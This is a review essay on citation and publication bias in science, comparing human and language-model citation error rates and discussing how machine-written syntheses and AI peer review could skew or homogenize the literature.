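*Citation bias*, Gøtzsche's 2021 history of the subject, describes a test of 38 reviews that recommended physical measures against house dust mites for people with asthma. For each review, Gøtzsche's team compared the share of favourable trials in the reference list with the share among all trials published at least two years before the review. The reference list was more favourable in 27 reviews, about the same in 10 and less favourable in one. All 38 reviews had reached a positive conclusion, so they probably overstate the bias among reviews in general. Gøtzsche had also co-written a systematic review that found no benefit from the measures. Nobody seems to have run this test on machine-written reviews.

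The bias can also favor unsupportive trials. In eight reviews of pneumococcal vaccines, unsupportive trials were about twice as likely as supportive ones to appear. Most of the unsupportive trials were newer, so the reviewers may simply have preferred recent work.

*Scientific citations favor positive results* (Duyx, Urlings and colleagues, 2017) combined evidence from 52 studies of citation bias. Articles with statistically significant results received 1.6 times as many citations as those without (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 1.8). Articles whose authors concluded that their hypothesis was supported received 2.7 times as many (2.0 to 3.7). In a literature split evenly between two sides, the positive side would receive 62% of the citations at the first ratio and 73% at the second. The evidence of bias was strongest in biomedicine and weakest in the natural sciences.

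Gøtzsche objects that the search missed two studies from his own group. One of the 52 studies found that significant results had no citation advantage after adjustment for journal prestige. Gøtzsche replies that this adjustment can hide a real effect, since a positive result may be the reason a prestigious journal accepted the paper. Whichever explanation is right, a reader who follows reference lists will meet too many positive studies. Later work by the Dutch team on six biomedical questions linked citation to positive findings and to prominent authors and journals, so people share some of the models' preference for well-known papers.

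### Which human and machine error rates can be compared?

In *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, Baethge and Jergas (2025) pooled 46 studies that checked about 32,000 citations by human authors against their sources. They estimate that 16.9% were wrong in some way (14.1% to 20.0%) and that 8.0% had major errors, in which the source did not support the claim at all. For instance, one author made a claim about memory in Korsakoff's syndrome and cited sources that never mention the condition. A typical minor error was writing "42 patients" when the source described 42 abscesses in 40 patients. The error rate has not improved since the 1980s.

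Error rates vary widely around the average, and by their calculation a new study could find anything from 5% to 46%. The rate also depends on whether researchers divide the errors by the number of references or by the number of times authors cite them, since a paper may cite one reference repeatedly. *Accuracy of cited “facts” in medical research articles* reports errors in 14.5% of cited statements, or about 24 errors for every 100 references.

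| Measure | People | Models | Is the comparison fair? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrasting share of citations | 19% | 11% to 17% | Yes: same gaps, same judge |
| Match with Cochrane's answers on MedEvidence | 72% | 62% (best model) | Yes, but with only 60 human answers |
| Citations that do not support the claim | 8% | 8% to 20% (DeepSeek-V4 and Qwen3.6, two judges) | Only roughly |
| Statements without support from a source | No figure | About 30% (GPT-4o with search) | No |
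| Reviews that favour positive trials | 27 of 38, on one topic | No figure | No |

The third row compares medical articles, which people checked, with answers to unsettled research questions, which LLM judges checked against abstracts. It suggests that the better of these open models were not far from human authors. Human checkers also found minor errors in 7.8% of citations, but this figure has no close match in Jeong's audit, where the nearest label, "partial support", is a much looser category. For the fourth row, none of the 46 human studies counted claims that lacked a needed citation. Audits of fabricated references do not separate people from models.

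Peters and Chin-Yee's comparison of models with medical experts is one of the fairest, but it holds the models to a high standard. The dust-mite reviews show that ordinary human reviews can be poor.

### Results that never reach the literature

Publication bias keeps unwelcome results out of the journals that reviewers search. De Vries, Roest and colleagues (2018) measured this bias across 105 antidepressant trials in *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy*. Drug companies had to register these trials with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), so the team could see the results that no journal had published.

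The FDA judged 53 trials positive and 52 negative or questionable. Journals published 52 of the positive trials but only 25 of the others. Ten of those 25 looked positive in print, because the articles had left out unfavourable outcomes or swapped the main outcome for a better one. Most of the remaining 15 described the result more favourably than it warranted, and only four plainly reported that the drug had done no better than a placebo. The positive trials then received about three times as many citations as the negative ones.

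As a result, 62 of the 77 published trials (81%) appeared positive, whereas only half of all the trials, published or not, were positive. A research tool that read all 77 and cited both sides in exact proportion would still make the findings look more consistent than they were. De Vries and colleagues regard antidepressants as effective, so the problem is exaggeration. The problem has also shrunk, as journals published all 25 trials that ended in 2004 or later, including nine negative ones.

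Chauhan (2026), in *Dead Science Walking*, argues that automated research could make such gaps worse. A search retrieves the published successes, a model turns them into a confident account, and an automated reviewer rewards it for being fluent and well cited. One example is ego depletion, the idea that using self-control wears it out. A large multi-lab replication found little support for it, but a tool that retrieved only the older papers could propose new treatments based on it without inventing anything.

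Chauhan defines a "null result gap" as the share of published hypotheses that the literature presents as successful, minus the share that are true or replicate. For psychology, Chauhan uses 92% and 36%, a gap of 0.56. Despite its name, the measure excludes unpublished hypotheses. If each antidepressant trial counted as a separate hypothesis, the gap would be only 0.13 (81% minus 68%), because neither share would include the 27 unpublished negative trials.

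*Dead Science Walking* also estimates that searching, writing and automated review together amplify the distortion by a factor of 2.18 (1.4 × 1.3 × 1.2). Chauhan chose the three multipliers by judgment, using effects from related research, and calls them first-order estimates. Nobody measured them in a working system, so the number adds little to the argument. The main remedy, a searchable record of failed and inconclusive studies, does not depend on it. *Ending publication bias* (Curry, Mercado-Lara and colleagues, 2025) calls for researchers to make such results public for the sake of human readers too.

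### When syntheses become sources

Machine-written text is already part of the literature that later tools search. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) points out that once later papers repeat a false reference, it appears to have a citation history. One-sided syntheses could spread the same way. Chauhan calls one version "ghost evidence", in which several systems draw the same conclusion from the same incomplete literature and a later system cites them as independent support.

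Kuhle (2026), in *AI-Augmented Research*, models mathematically when this would mislead a summary of the whole literature. In the model, a very large number of papers answer a yes-or-no question that has a true answer. Each careful paper is right with probability $q > 1/2$, and the careful papers' errors are independent. A share $s$ of the papers instead repeat one AI's answer, so they are all right or all wrong together. The summary reports the majority view.

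Adopting the AI's answer does no harm when the AI is right. When it is wrong, the only correct papers are the careful ones that got the answer right, a share of $q(1-s)$. They form a majority only if

$$q(1-s) > \tfrac{1}{2}, \quad \text{that is,} \quad s < 1 - \frac{1}{2q}$$

If careful papers are right 80% of the time, the threshold is 0.375. The summary is always right below the threshold, but above it the summary is right only when the AI is, a state Kuhle calls captured consensus. If the AI is right 90% of the time, the summary's error rate would jump from 0 to 10% at the threshold, and every reader would get the same wrong answer.

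A summary that can recognise the adopting papers could count them for less. If each has a weight $w$ between 0 and 1, their effective share is

$$\frac{sw}{sw + 1 - s}$$

A share of 0.6 at half weight gives 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.4), or about 0.43. That is still above the threshold of 0.375, so halving the weight would not be enough to fix this summary. The weight would have to fall below 0.4, or careful papers would have to be right more than 87.5% of the time.

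AI peer review makes capture easier. Suppose an AI referee accepts every paper that agrees with it but only half of those that disagree. When the AI is wrong, it rejects only correct papers, and the share of authors who must use AI for its errors to dominate falls from 0.375 to about 0.17. If it accepted fewer than a quarter of dissenting papers, its errors would dominate even if no author had used AI. Kuhle's remedy is to base summaries on unreviewed preprints, but machine-written papers are also easiest to post as preprints. After a surge of AI-generated submissions, arXiv stopped accepting computer-science review articles that had not passed peer review in October 2025.

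The share $s$ counts only papers that adopt the AI's answer without independent work. A scientist who runs a trial and has a model polish the English still counts as careful, so estimates of how many papers contain AI-written text would overstate $s$. If the adopting papers used the AI's answer only half the time and otherwise relied on independent work, a share of 0.6 would have the same effect as 0.3, which is well below the threshold.

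The assumption of a single AI is more plausible than it looks. Kuhle cites a study of more than 350 language models in which, on one leaderboard, two models gave the same answer 60% of the time when both were wrong. The majority rule is harder to defend because it is vote counting. A summary that gave more weight to large, well-run trials could resist the influence of many papers with no data. Human papers are not independent either. In Greenberg's network, hundreds of supportive citations traced back to four papers from one laboratory.

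### Is the literature narrowing?

Kuhle's result is a theorem about a hypothetical literature, and no study has measured $s$ in a real one. Field data do support one part of the model, that researchers produce more papers when writing takes less effort. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2.1 million preprints posted up to June 2024. After authors began to use language models, their output rose by 36% on arXiv, 53% on bioRxiv and 60% on SSRN relative to similar authors who had not.

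The same data are evidence against the fear that AI sends everyone to the same famous papers. Authors who adopted the tools became 11.9% more likely to cite books, and the works they cited were about 0.4 years younger and slightly less cited than before. After Microsoft added an AI chat to Bing, readers who reached arXiv through the search engine also turned to newer and less-cited papers.

Feng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation*, found a similar pattern in 69,209 health informatics papers. Papers with signs of AI writing cited more references, on a wider range of topics. Their titles and abstracts were closer to the typical language of their field, which could mean clearer writing or less variety.

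These results conflict with the narrower range of references that models choose when working alone. The most likely reason is that many of these authors used AI to edit their text but chose their own references. Kusumegi and colleagues' data also end before deep research tools appeared, and neither study can show that AI caused the changes. Neither study recorded which side of a dispute the cited papers took, so an author could cite newer, more obscure and more varied papers that all reach the same conclusion.

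### Do readers notice the difference?

*LLM or Human?* (Akpinar, Avula and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 69 readers with a machine learning background could recognise machine-written abstracts. The study used three versions of the abstract for each of 150 research papers from before ChatGPT: the original, one edited by the small model Llama 3.1 8B, and one the same model wrote from the full paper.

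About half the readers had to guess which version they were reading. They were right in 35 of 98 cases (36%), when chance would give 33%. They recognised only 3 of the 33 fully machine-written abstracts and attributed 20 of them to a human working alone. Yet they reported moderate confidence. Some relied on misleading cues, such as assuming a machine had written a human's abstract because it lacked results.

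The other readers knew who had written each version. On a scale from −2 to 2, their trust averaged 0.83 for the edited abstracts, 0.78 for the human ones and 0.54 for the machine-written ones. Readers who had to guess gave the machine-written abstracts the highest average, 0.51, but none of their three averages differed reliably from neutral. So any preference for human writing seems to have come more from the label than from the text.

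A stronger model's writing would probably be at least as hard to detect. But the study examined the style and apparent quality of single-paper abstracts, not their accuracy. A reader of a literature synthesis has to notice that studies are missing, and the prose may not show this, whether a person or a model wrote it.
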